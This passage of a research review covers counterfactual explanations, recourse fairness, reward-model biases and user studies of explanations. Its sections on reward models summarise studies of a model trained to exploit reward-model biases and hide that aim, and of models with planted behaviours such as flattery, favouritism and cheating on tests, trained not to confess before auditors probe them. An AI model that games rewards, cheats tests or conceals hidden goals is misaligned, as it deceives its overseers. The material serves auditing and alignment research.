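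*Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?* (Cavus and Yardimci, 2026) reports a broader comparison across five datasets, three types of model and three ways of finding counterfactuals. It also tests three ways of making predictions fairer by adjusting the training data. One of these, reweighting, gives some examples more influence so that group membership and outcome are less closely linked. Reweighting often brought the groups' approval rates closer together, but the average gap between groups in distance to the counterfactual rose from 0.0076 to 0.0121.

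Fairer predictions therefore did not reliably bring fairer recourse, but the size of the harm is doubtful. The distance is the average change per feature, as a share of that feature's range, so the gap grew by less than half a percent of the range. Cavus and Yardimci also count a gap as zero whenever it favours the disadvantaged group, so random variation can only push the average up. Some samples were very small, with only 14 refused people from the disadvantaged group in the German data.

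They recommend another adjustment, preferential resampling, which duplicates or removes training examples near the decision boundary. Their evidence for it is mixed. On income data with logistic regression, it raised the disadvantaged group's approval rate from 32% to 112% of the other group's, within the range they consider fair. But among people who deserved a favourable decision, the same ratio rose from 93% to 177%, far outside that range. Its clearest reported benefit for recourse was a smaller gap in how far past the threshold the counterfactuals went, but the differences between adjustments on that measure were not statistically significant.

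The method of finding counterfactuals had a clearer effect. One method matches each refused person with the most similar real person whom the model accepted, and it placed a larger burden on disadvantaged groups. These groups have fewer accepted members in the data, so the nearest example may be further away. An evolutionary search that could construct new profiles left almost no gap in distance between groups. A lender could therefore widen or narrow the measured gap by changing its explanation software, without changing any decisions. However, neither method used reachable sets, so some of the closer counterfactuals may be impossible for anyone to reach.

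## Experiments on language models and reward models

Reward models create incentives for language models, as credit scores do for loan applicants. An applicant can change their profile in only a limited number of ways, but a language model can write almost anything, so it can make almost any change that raises its reward. But text has no ready-made list of features like income and debt, and it is hard to change one property of an answer, such as its length, without changing others. Most tests of explanations for reward models therefore depend on how well researchers can rewrite a text.

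### How a quirk becomes an incentive

Developers usually make a reward model by giving a language model a final layer that outputs a single number. Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, describe the standard training, which uses pairs of responses to the same prompt where people have marked the better one. If $r(x, y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, the predicted probability that people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

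$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2))}}.$$

Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. A difference of 0.4 points corresponds to a 60% probability that a person chooses the higher-scoring response, and a difference of 2.2 points to 90%. A single score means nothing by itself, because adding 10 to every response's score wouldn't change the probabilities. Scales also vary between models. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on the same benchmark, and the average score of the better responses ranged from about 0.4 to about 18.

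A language model then writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the developers adjust the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The reward model is only a substitute for human judgement, and training favours whatever raises the score. For example, if people often chose longer answers because those contained more information, the reward model may have learned to reward length itself, and the language model may then learn to pad its answers.

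In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on invented documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a liking for film recommendations or for unnecessary decimal places. They then trained it to favour responses that exploited most of these biases. The model also began to exploit five biases left out of this second stage, which suggests that it had learned to pursue high reward in general, not only the specific habits it was trained on. After further training to hide this aim, it almost never revealed it under automated questioning. However, the reward came from a classifier that counted the planted biases, so the experiment does not show that the quirks of a real reward model have the same effect.

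Researchers applied explanation methods to learned rewards before reward models for text were common. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) used saliency maps (heatmaps) and deliberately altered inputs to study learned rewards for agents in simulated environments. They found that these rewards often relied on incidental details of the environment. The saliency maps also tended to highlight changes in reward that didn't matter. This problem is especially likely with rewards because some changes to a reward, like the 10 points above, don't affect which behaviour is best.

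### Contrastive explanations

Jiang and colleagues adapted counterfactual explanations to pairs of responses. They chose 15 attributes in advance, including helpfulness, harmlessness, correctness and verbosity. For each attribute, GPT-4o picked out the relevant words in a response and rewrote the text around them, making the higher-scoring response worse on that attribute or the lower-scoring one better. They called a rewrite a counterfactual if it reversed the reward model's ranking of the pair, and a semifactual if it did not.

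Reversals were fairly easy to find. The method found at least one counterfactual for both responses in 69% and 80% of pairs on two datasets of short conversations, and in 33% on a dataset of longer responses. Two methods that rewrote responses without a list of attributes succeeded in at most 26% of pairs.

An attribute's flip rate is the share of rewrites that reverse the ranking, averaged over many pairs. Jiang and colleagues could partly check these rates because only one of their three reward models had been trained on a dataset about avoiding harm. On prompts from that dataset, this model's rankings depended more on harmlessness and related attributes than the other two models' rankings did.

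Rewriting can also show that two reward models agree for different reasons. In one example, a user asked about the owner of a phone number, and both models scored the response that withheld private information higher. The first model reversed its ranking when GPT-4o made that response less appropriate, less relevant or less assertive. The second, whose training included the data on avoiding harm, reversed its ranking only for changes in sensitivity and informativeness. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the second model had a more trustworthy basis for its choice. They chose this example because it matched each model's overall pattern, so it illustrates the flip rates but isn't separate evidence for them.

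Flip rates are a poor measure of incentives, though. A rewrite that lowers a response's score by 3 points doesn't reverse a lead of 4, while one that lowers it by half a point reverses a lead of 0.3. More seriously, flip rates miss some of the incentives a developer would most want to find. When a user asked about betting on dog fights, the better response declined to help, and adding disrespectful language or false information to it raised its score. Because the ranking stayed the same, these rewrites counted as semifactuals, as did rewrites with no effect. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their categories don't separate the two cases, so a developer should also read the individual scores, which do.

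### Rewriting twice

GPT-4o may also make unrequested changes, and the reward model may respond to those instead. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to remove this error when estimating an attribute's average effect on the score.

Comparing the average scores of positive and negative responses isolates the effect of tone only if the responses don't differ in other ways that affect the score. If the negative responses also contain more typing errors, the comparison measures the effect of the errors too, and a reward model could appear to reward a positive tone even if tone has no effect on its scores.

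Rewriting each response with the opposite tone only partly solves this. The original and the rewrite have the same topic and mostly the same content, but language models tend to correct typing errors even when told to change only the tone. The two then differ in both tone and errors.

Reber and colleagues therefore rewrite the rewrite, so that it regains the original attribute, and leave the original out of the comparison. Let $\text{Re}(y, 1)$ be a rewrite of $y$ that has the attribute and $\text{Re}(y, 0)$ one that lacks it. For a response that starts with the attribute, the estimated effect is

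$$r\bigl(x, \text{Re}(\text{Re}(y, 0), 1)\bigr) - r\bigl(x, \text{Re}(y, 0)\bigr).$$

For a response that starts without it, the estimate is

$$r\bigl(x, \text{Re}(y, 1)\bigr) - r\bigl(x, \text{Re}(\text{Re}(y, 1), 0)\bigr).$$

The rewriter has processed both texts in each comparison, so it has corrected the typing errors in both. Averaging over all responses gives the overall effect.

The method is unbiased under two assumptions:

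- The side effects of rewriting do not depend on its direction. The rewriter must be as likely to correct errors when it makes a text positive as when it makes it negative.
- The side effects add to the score separately from the attribute. An error must cost the same number of points in a positive text as in a negative one.

Under these assumptions, simple algebra shows what each comparison measures. Let $T$ be the true effect of the attribute. Let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the average contributions of typing errors to the scores of original responses with and without the attribute, respectively, and let $m$ be the contribution that remains after rewriting. Suppose the two groups are otherwise alike.

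| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Responses with the attribute against responses without it | $T + (m_1 - m_0)$ |
| One rewrite, starting with the attribute | $T + (m_1 - m)$ |
| One rewrite, starting without it | $T + (m - m_0)$ |
| Two rewrites | $T$ |

If half of the responses have the attribute, averaging the two single-rewrite results gives $T + (m_1 - m_0)/2$. A single rewrite therefore removes only half of the error in the simple comparison.

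To test the method on an attribute whose true effect they knew, Reber and colleagues added typos to film reviews, but only to those that started with a vowel. A reward model's score should depend on the typos but not on the first letter, so the true effect of starting with a vowel should be close to zero. One review with typos scored −7.6. Its rewrite, which started with a consonant and had no typos, scored −5.6, and so did the second rewrite, which started with a vowel again. The single rewrite therefore suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points, while the double rewrite, which compares the two rewrites with each other, correctly gives zero. Over the whole dataset, the simple comparison and the single rewrite became less accurate as the number of typos grew, while the double rewrite stayed near zero.

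They also measured the effect of length on a classifier that detects positive sentiment, which should not depend on length. As they made the long reviews in the sample increasingly positive, the estimate from the simple comparison changed a lot, the estimate from the single rewrite drifted slightly, and the estimate from the double rewrite didn't change.

The typing errors are an easy case because the rewriter corrects them in both directions, so their effect cancels. Other side effects depend on the direction. If every rewrite meant to make an answer more helpful also adds a list, and every rewrite meant to make it less helpful removes the list, the list's effect does not cancel. It may also be unclear whether the list is a side effect or part of what makes the answer helpful. Reber and colleagues note that the wording of the instruction partly determines which attribute the experiment measures,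 and that judging the rewrites is subjective. They recommend reading a sample of rewrites and revising the instruction until the rewrites look right.

### Whether reward models still reward length

On leading reward models, the double rewrite gave much smaller estimates of the effects of length, complexity and helpfulness than the simple comparison did. Reber and colleagues suggest that the well-known bias towards long answers may be mainly an artefact of how people measured it. They also compared a reward model with a successor whose developers had tried to remove several biases, including length bias. The successor improved less on length than the simple comparison indicated, and its developers may have introduced a penalty for complexity.

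Fein and colleagues report that length bias persists in all five reward models they tested. They used school mathematics problems because making a solution longer need not change whether it is correct. For each problem, they collected a correct solution of about 170 words and an incorrect one of similar length, then had a language model pad the correct one to about 480 words. If length had no influence, the padded solution would score higher than the incorrect one as often as the original does.

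| Reward model | Short correct solution wins | Padded correct solution wins | Correlation of score with length on a general benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 0.61 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 0.47 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 0.30 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 0.37 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 0.27 |

The oldest model did not distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones of the same length, but strongly rewarded padding. The four newer models penalised padding, sometimes enough to rank a wrong answer above a correct one. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues think this overcorrected.

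The two studies measure different things. Reber and colleagues estimate how much the score changes on average when a response becomes longer, and they use "length bias" to mean a preference for longer responses. Fein and colleagues measure how often padding changes the result when a correct answer is compared with an incorrect one, and they count a penalty for length as a bias too. They also tested different reward models. Their results are therefore compatible with the claim that simple measurements exaggerate the preference for longer responses.

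On the mathematics problems, where correctness stays fixed, four of the five models give longer responses lower scores. All five correlations in the last column of the table are still positive, probably because the longer responses in the benchmark are also better in other ways. Anyone who only plotted scores against length would conclude that all five models reward length.

Fein and colleagues compare an original solution with a single rewrite, the design Reber and colleagues warn against. A fairly small language model padded the solutions and may have made them clumsier or introduced mistakes, which could explain some of the penalty. Shortening the padded solutions again and comparing the padded and re-shortened versions would help to test this.

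Fein and colleagues also averaged the models' internal representations of padded solutions and of short ones, took the difference between the two averages as a direction, and removed it from the representation before the model computed its score. The AllenAI model then ranked padded correct solutions above incorrect ones 75.5% of the time instead of 56.2%, with almost no change for short solutions. For the older model, the correlation between score and length on the general benchmark fell from 0.61 to 0.07, so the direction tracked length in that model. In the newer models, the direction might also include other things the padding changed.

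The same study found other incentives that developers are unlikely to want. Starting a correct answer with doubt lowered its success rate against a wrong answer by an average of 22.6 percentage points. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models agreed with it in 24% to 63% of cases, even on questions that they otherwise got right. Training a language model on such scores rewards it for sounding certain and agreeing with users. Fein and colleagues found these incentives without attributions. They tested for suspected biases by changing the text and scoring it again, much like the direct queries that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend.

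### Searching for incentives nobody suspected

Nobody would think to check whether a reward model likes three spaces between words. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, found this quirk with an automated search of Skywork-V2-8B, which was then at the top of a leading benchmark for reward models. It is the same model as Skywork-Llama-8B in the table above. The search works on one topic at a time:

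1. Several language models answer prompts on the topic, and the reward model scores the answers. Another language model reads the answers with their scores and proposes properties that might explain the high scores.
2. For each property, a language model rewrites the answers once to have it and once to lack it. The reward model scores both versions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 acts as a judge and picks the better one.
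3. The program keeps the properties that gain the most reward and do worst with the judge.
4. A language model proposes variations on these, and the program returns to step 2.

The survivors go through a stricter test on new prompts, with rewriters from three companies so that one rewriter's habits are less likely to explain the result. Both versions of each answer also come from a rewriter, which should cancel some side effects in the same way as rewriting twice.

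The search covered 20 topics and produced 17 candidate biases on 7 of them. On a final set of unseen prompts, 10 of the 17 held up, meaning that the reward model significantly favoured the property and the judge significantly disfavoured it. The bias towards extra spaces emerged from questions about the assistant's political opinions. One sampled answer contained a typing error, so the first proposal was that the reward model favoured such errors. It did not, and repeated words scored even lower. Extra spaces, the next variation, raised the score by 0.91 points, and triple spaces raised it by 0.41 on a later batch of prompts. By the formula above, a gain of 0.41 gives the oddly spaced answer about a 60% chance of being preferred. The effect appeared on many other conversational topics, but not all.

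A more worrying bias appeared on questions about plausible events that never happened, where the reward model gave higher scores to responses with an unsourced quotation from a named official. Wang and colleagues suspected a more general cause and tested invented details of any kind. These raised the score by 2.52 points on average, but the judge preferred the version with invented details only 16% of the time. A language model trained on these scores would be rewarded for making things up. The search had found only a narrow instance of this problem, so its descriptions of biases are better treated as leads than as finished explanations.

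Wang and colleagues also measured known formatting preferences. Over a broad mix of prompts, adding a list changed the score by 0.02 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. On requests for how-to guides, a list raised it by 2.30. An average over all prompts can therefore hide a strong incentive that exists only for some of them, even if the estimate is correct. The double rewrite has the same limitation unless it is run separately on each kind of prompt.

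What counts as a bias in this study depends on the judge. Two of the ten confirmed biases are recommending a mental health professional to a distressed person who believes a conspiracy theory, and adding steps for reporting unethical behaviour when a user asks for help with it. Some people would consider these improvements. Here the search shows that the reward model and the judge disagree, but not which of them is right.

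The method also misses some preferences. In a test with planted preferences, its first step often missed the right property when very few or nearly all of the sampled answers had it. A reward model's bias also may never affect the language model trained on it. For example, a language model that never writes triple spaces is never rewarded for them, so training can't reinforce the habit. Wang and colleagues still think such biases are worth knowing about, because it is hard to predict which ones training will reinforce.

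### Testing explanations by adding and removing the behaviour

All of these methods need new rewrites for every question. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained language models to name behaviours that explain why one response scored higher than another, when told which one did. A typical explanation is that the better response "directly answers the question before providing additional context".

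He and colleagues use two tests for each explanation. A rewriter adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring response, whose score should rise, and removes it from the higher-scoring response, whose score should fall. During training, they ran these tests on many candidate explanations and taught the explainer to favour those that passed both. They then evaluated it on 300 new pairs, with three explanations for each. The table shows the percentage of explanations that passed both tests. It gives a range where they trained three explainers from different language models.

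| Source of the explanation | FsfairX | Skywork 1.7B | RM-Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive explanations | 21.1 | 23.1 | 19.2 |
| GPT-4o | 35.6 | 35.0 | 38.1 |
| RewardExplainer before training on test results | 31.8–33.0 | 25.5–27.7 | 35.9–39.9 |
| RewardExplainer after it | 44.4–48.4 | 38.0–41.4 | 42.9–45.3 |

The best explainer failed at least one of the tests more than half of the time, even on the reward model where it did best. This happened although the explainer had trained on tests of the same kind and the tests are lenient, since any change in the right direction, however small, appears to count as a pass. Plausible explanations of a reward model's choices are evidently easy to write and often wrong, so a developer should run the tests on an explanation before relying on it.

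The comparison with contrastive explanations is limited because it didn't use Jiang and colleagues' full method. Their method tries all 15 attributes and reports how the score changed each time, whereas in the comparison GPT-4o read the pair and picked three. The 21% therefore shows that attributes picked from a short general list are often wrong, not that the original method misreports its experiments. Many of the attributes probably failed because the two responses didn't differ on them. Random changes in score would pass each test about half the time, but these explanations passed the adding test only 27% of the time and the removing test 28%.

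Requiring both tests may also be too strict for some purposes. Someone who wants to improve a low-scoring response only needs adding the behaviour to raise the score, and the best explainer's suggestions did this 65% of the time. Removing the same behaviour from a good response may barely change its score if the response has enough other merits.

An explanation can pass both tests and still describe undesirable behaviour. In one of He and colleagues' examples, the prompt is to solve $2v - 24 + 26 = 0$, for which the answer is −1. One response worked through the steps and arrived at 24, and the other just gave 4. The reward model scored the longer response more than 2 points higher, and one explanation was that it presented the solution step by step. Adding steps to the short response raised its score by 1.3 points, and removing them from the long one lowered its score by 3.6. The explanation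 seems accurate, and it shows a developer that this reward model can reward step-by-step presentation even when the mathematics is wrong.

He and colleagues used such findings to repair the reward models. For RM-Mistral, they identified six suspicious behaviours, such as padding and needlessly formal wording. They added these behaviours to worse responses and trained the model to keep ranking those responses lower. Its accuracy on a benchmark that tests resistance to tricks for gaining reward rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so most of the gain didn't depend on the explanations. On the Skywork model, the targeted data outperformed ordinary data by only 0.4 percentage points.

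### Asking a language model about its own decisions

When a language model makes the decision itself, researchers can also ask it for a counterfactual. For example, if a model predicts a low income for someone, they can ask it for the smallest change to that person's details that would have led it to predict a high one. They can easily check the answer by giving the changed details back to the model and seeing what it predicts.

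In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) asked language models to write counterfactuals for their own predictions. When asked simply for a counterfactual, the models usually changed the input enough to change the prediction, but by much more than necessary. When asked for the smallest sufficient change, they usually changed the input too little to change the prediction. The pattern held across several models and datasets.

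Both failures matter for anyone trying to learn what the model rewards. If a model changes a person's education, job and working hours together, the result doesn't show which change was needed or how large it had to be. If the change is too small, a person who follows it gets the same decision as before. Checking whether the decision changes takes one more query, so there is little excuse for reporting this kind of counterfactual untested. But this check catches only the second failure. Finding out whether a smaller change would have worked requires searching many inputs, as with any other model.

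### Which tools help an auditor

An auditor often has to find out what is wrong with a model without knowing what to look for. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared tools for this task on 56 language models with planted behaviours. The 14 behaviours included flattering the user, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic. They planted each behaviour by training on either example conversations or documents describing it, then used two methods to train the models not to admit to it.

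The auditor was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model under investigation in every set-up, and in most it had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour.

| What the auditor could use | Audits that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus raw text for the model to continue, with many varied inputs written by a helper model | 58.0% |
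| Chat, plus having the model write the user's next message, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus fixing the opening words of the model's answer, with the same help | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without the helper model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat, plus summaries of conversations from an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus altering the model's internal state to make it more honest | 22.3% |

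The most useful tools changed how the auditor prompted the model and supplied it with many varied inputs. Tools that read or altered the model's internal state helped on some models, mainly those that were trained on documents and received the weaker training against confession. On the hardest models, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

None of AuditBench's 13 set-ups included feature attribution or a method for generating counterfactual explanations. The closest was probably the sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into components that people can often interpret. It indicates which concepts are active inside the model, but it doesn't measure how much each part of the input contributed to the output. AuditBench shows that some other tools help and that a new tool has to outperform an auditor who simply asks the model questions, but it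 provides no evidence on whether attribution would work for this task.

Informal counterfactuals played a part in some successful audits. Plain chat rarely uncovered the model's favouritism towards Anthropic's researchers. When the auditor used a tool that had the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. This led the auditor to compare how the model treated people from different AI companies, and the comparison exposed the favouritism. With this tool, the auditor succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on the models with the weaker training against confession.

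Auditors sometimes guessed wrong even when they had good evidence. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming tasks by writing code that only passed the given tests. The sparse autoencoder picked out components related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Auditors also wasted time on false leads. A tool meant to make models more honest often led the models to confess to faults they didn't have. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore recommend testing a tool by whether the auditor reaches the right conclusion with it, not only by whether its output contains the relevant information.

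## Studies of people who use explanations

The auditor in AuditBench sometimes had good evidence about a model and still guessed wrong. People can likewise draw the wrong conclusion from a correct explanation, so they may learn nothing from it about what the model rewards. The practical test is whether people who have seen an explanation can predict what the model will do.

### Predicting a model's output

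In forward simulation, a person sees an input and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input and its output, then predicts the output for a changed version of that input. The second task is closer to the situation of a refused applicant, who knows the decision on one application and wants to know what would happen with a different one. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) uses a version that is closer still, in which people have to find a change that alters the prediction.

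Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran the first two tests with undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The students predicted the outputs of neural networks that judged whether a film review was positive, or whether a person in census data earned more than \$50,000. They saw one of five kinds of explanation:

- LIME.
- Anchor, which lists conditions that make the prediction very likely to stay the same.
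- Decision Boundary, which shows a counterfactual and the edits that lead to it.
- Prototype, which is a different model that classifies each input by its most similar learned example and shows that example.
- Composite, which combines the other four.

In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its output for up to 32 new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and repeated the predictions. Using new inputs matters because a LIME explanation includes an estimate of the model's output, so a student who saw one for a test input could copy that estimate. Hase and Bansal also chose inputs on which the model was right only half the time, so that students couldn't succeed by giving the true answer.

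The table shows how many percentage points students gained once they had explanations. The first two columns combine both tests and the next two combine both datasets, so every response counts once in each pair of columns.

| Explanation | Census data | Film reviews | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before explanations | 70.7% | 62.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +11.3 | +1.0 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
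| Anchor | +5.0 | +1.7 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +1.7 | +3.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision Boundary | +5.3 | −1.9 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +0.3 | +3.8 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of the 20 changes were statistically significant, those for LIME on census data and Prototype in the counterfactual test. Chance alone would produce about one such result in 20 comparisons. The margins of error were 8 to 13 points, so the other methods may also help a little. But no group repeated the test without explanations, so practice may account for some of the gains.

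In one film review, changing three words switched the network's prediction from positive to negative, but LIME had given each of those words a weight below 0.04, against a starting value of 0.91. A student who trusted those weights would have expected no change. With explanations of any kind, only 7 of 13 responses were correct.

Students also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction. LIME had the highest average rating on both datasets, although it barely helped with film reviews. Composite came second on both, although it added almost nothing on census data. In the counterfactual test, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −3 and +5 points. Ratings are therefore a poor substitute for measuring people's accuracy.

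### When the explanation is known to be correct

A low score in a simulation test can mean that the explanation was wrong, or that it was right and people couldn't use it. Hase and Bansal's design cannot distinguish these cases, but *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did so by setting in advance how correct each explanation would be.

Baer and colleagues showed 200 people wavy lines that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. The class depended on whether a peak or a valley had been added to the line, among random ups and downs of similar size. A heatmap highlighted the part of the line that the AI had supposedly used. In the fully correct version, the heatmap covered the added peak or valley. In the other versions, the researchers shifted it sideways so that it covered only part of the peak or valley. Participants practised on 20 lines with feedback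 and then predicted the class of 20 more without feedback.

| Overlap of the heatmap with the deciding part | Average accuracy | Participants who described the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The correctness of the heatmaps mattered, since nobody in the bottom two groups got more than 75% right. The difference between the top two groups could be chance. Even with perfect heatmaps, many people stayed near 50% while others did very well. The heatmap showed where to look, but participants still had to work out that a peak meant one class and a valley the other. Readers of an attribution face a similar task when they learn that a feature matters but not which direction of change would help.

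Some participants predicted well but described the wrong pattern, so a good score doesn't prove that someone understood the rule. Participants' ratings of the explanations matched their accuracy only in the group shown fully correct heatmaps. In practice, people rarely know whether an explanation is correct, so they can't rely on their sense that they understand it.

Baer and colleagues designed their artificial task so that common sense would be useless. A loan applicant, by contrast, knows that lenders like high incomes, and such knowledge would help with some features and could mislead with others.

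### Explanations that language models write

Language models can explain their own answers in prose, which is easier to read than a heatmap. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 volunteers a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer and asked them to predict its answer to a related question, first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it.

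With explanations, the accuracy of people's predictions rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. That is about 14 more correct predictions out of 700 (100 questions of each of seven types), which could easily be chance. But the explanations made people much more confident in their predictions, raising their average rating from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

The volunteers' comments suggest that an explanation helped when it stated a criterion that also applied to the second question. When the second question changed a condition that the explanation didn't mention, they had to guess. Some switched from a right prediction to a wrong one because of a plausible detail. One explanation compared mail carriers with more dangerous occupations, and a volunteer took this to mean that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

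Hong and Roth also gave the task to language models. With explanations, a weaker model improved by about 30 percentage points and a stronger one by about 15, both far more than the volunteers. The models' predictions matched the volunteers' only about 60% of the time, where chance would give 50%, so the models are poor substitutes for human participants. A developer who tested explanations only on language models could badly overestimate how much the explanations help people.

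### Choosing between explanations that disagree

In all these tests, researchers decided which explanation people saw, but people who build models often compute several and have to choose between them. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at US companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Twenty-two almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. They mostly meant that the methods picked out different top features, ranked the top features differently or gave them opposite signs. Nearly all thought the sizes of the numbers couldn't be compared between methods.

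Krishna and colleagues then measured disagreement between six methods: LIME, SHAP, the gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, and the gradient multiplied by the input. The simplest of their measures is the share of top features that two explanations have in common,

$$\text{feature agreement} = \frac{|\text{top}_k(A) \cap \text{top}_k(B)|}{k},$$

where $\text{top}_k(A)$ contains the $k$ features with the largest attributions in explanation $A$. Stricter measures also require the same rank or sign.

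Feature agreement can overstate how similar two explanations are. Krishna and colleagues compared the top five of the seven features in the COMPAS data. Any two sets of five out of seven share at least three, so the lowest possible score is 0.6, and two random rankings would average 0.71. Rank correlation is more informative because it compares the whole order. For a neural network trained on these data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for some defendants, meaning that features near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. Disagreement was generally worse on German credit data, which have 20 features. On news articles, most pairs of methods placed fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words at the same rank.

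Some of this disagreement arises because the methods correctly measure different things. On the COMPAS data, the gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and Integrated Gradients agreed closely with the gradient multiplied by the input, but methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. The same split appears in the earlier linear example. For the applicant with average income, the gradient ranks income first and Integrated Gradients ranks debt first.

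Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of explanations of the COMPAS network to 25 researchers and practitioners, 20 of whom had used such methods in their work, to see how they chose between them. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose SHAP in 66.7% of the cases where it was an option, and the gradient multiplied by the input in only 7.0%. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or how recently its paper was published. Another third were that an explanation matched the participant's intuition, and 23% were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data.

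None of these reasons involves checking the explanation against the model. Choosing by intuition is especially risky, because people most need an explanation when a model does something they wouldn't expect. Of the fourteen participants who had encountered disagreements in their own work, seven used personal rules of thumb to resolve them, five described no way to resolve them, and only two proposed measuring how faithful the explanations were. The sample is small, and habits may have changed since 2022.

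*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them. Practitioners would then not have to choose between methods, but agreement doesn't make an explanation useful. Fokkema and colleagues tested five methods on a rejected profile picture, and although the methods agreed perfectly, none showed how to get the picture accepted. Practitioners who want to know which feature would change a decision can query the model directly instead.

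### What people prefer to hear after a refusal

*Directive Explanations for Actionable Explainability in Machine Learning Applications* (Singh, Dourish and colleagues, 2021) compared three ways a lender can word its advice to a refused applicant. A plain counterfactual states the income or debt that would have led to a different decision. A specific directive adds an action, such as paying off a car loan, and a generic directive adds only a kind of action, such as reducing debt. Online workers played loan officers in 15 scenarios and ranked the wordings by how well they suited the customer.

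The specific directive came first in 49% of the 810 rankings, the generic one in 26% and the plain counterfactual in 25%. People who preferred directives often said that the customer would otherwise not know what to do next. But preferences varied between people and scenarios. Many called advice to find a better job or a second one condescending or impolite, and some noted that the customer might be unable to follow it. Three of the four scenarios in which the plain counterfactual was most popular were approvals, where the customer had nothing to fix.

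The study shows which wording sounds best to someone delivering the news. Singh and colleagues analysed answers from 54 people. None was an applicant who had been refused, and nobody carried out the advice. Singh and colleagues propose generating directives with a Markov decision process, as Shavit and Moses do, but they wrote the study's directives by hand, drawing on financial advice websites.

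A reasonable-sounding recommendation may also make people less likely to object. Budde and colleagues cite research in which people who found a recommendation reasonable were much more likely to accept the automated decision. This is good if the decision was sound and the advice works, but an applicant whose advice is impossible to follow may drop a justified complaint and gain nothing.

### Trying to follow the advice

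In *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (2025), Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos had people make plans from explanations and checked whether the plans worked. Participants played career counsellors for students whom an employer had refused an internship. Each student had zero to five stars in each of four skills, and a course added one star. Participants could choose up to four courses over three semesters. They had to get the student accepted as early as possible because the student was short of money.

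Half of the tasks came with a counterfactual, the nearest set of stars that the employer's model would accept. The other half came with reason codes, a list of the three most important skills in order. The model was a logistic regression and had no information about the course timetable. In some tasks, the courses that the counterfactual implied were available within two semesters. In others, they took three semesters, although a different selection of courses would have worked in two.

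| | Counterfactual | Reason codes |
|---|---|---|
| Students accepted | 78.5% | 77.2% |
| Semesters needed when the timetable suited the advice | 2.00 | 2.08 |
| Semesters needed when it did not | 2.90 | 2.47 |
| Participants who preferred this format | 74% | 26% |

The counterfactual did not lead to significantly more acceptances, and it delayed students by almost half a semester when it conflicted with the timetable. Most participants followed it exactly. With reason codes, they more often weighed the importance of a skill against how soon a course was available. They still preferred the counterfactual by almost three to one, so preference was again a poor predictor of results.

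In another experiment, showing how important each skill was did not improve on the plain list. Showing two counterfactuals instead of one led to more acceptances than reason codes did, but students still took longer when the timetable clashed with the advice.

These results favour feature lists more than real credit would. The reason codes ranked skills by the model's true weights, every skill could improve, and each course had the same effect. On the credit data that Cheon and colleagues tested, the top features from SHAP and LIME often included nothing that could get the applicant approved. The danger of following a single recommendation exactly probably does carry over to real credit, because real applicants also have circumstances that a lender's model leaves out.

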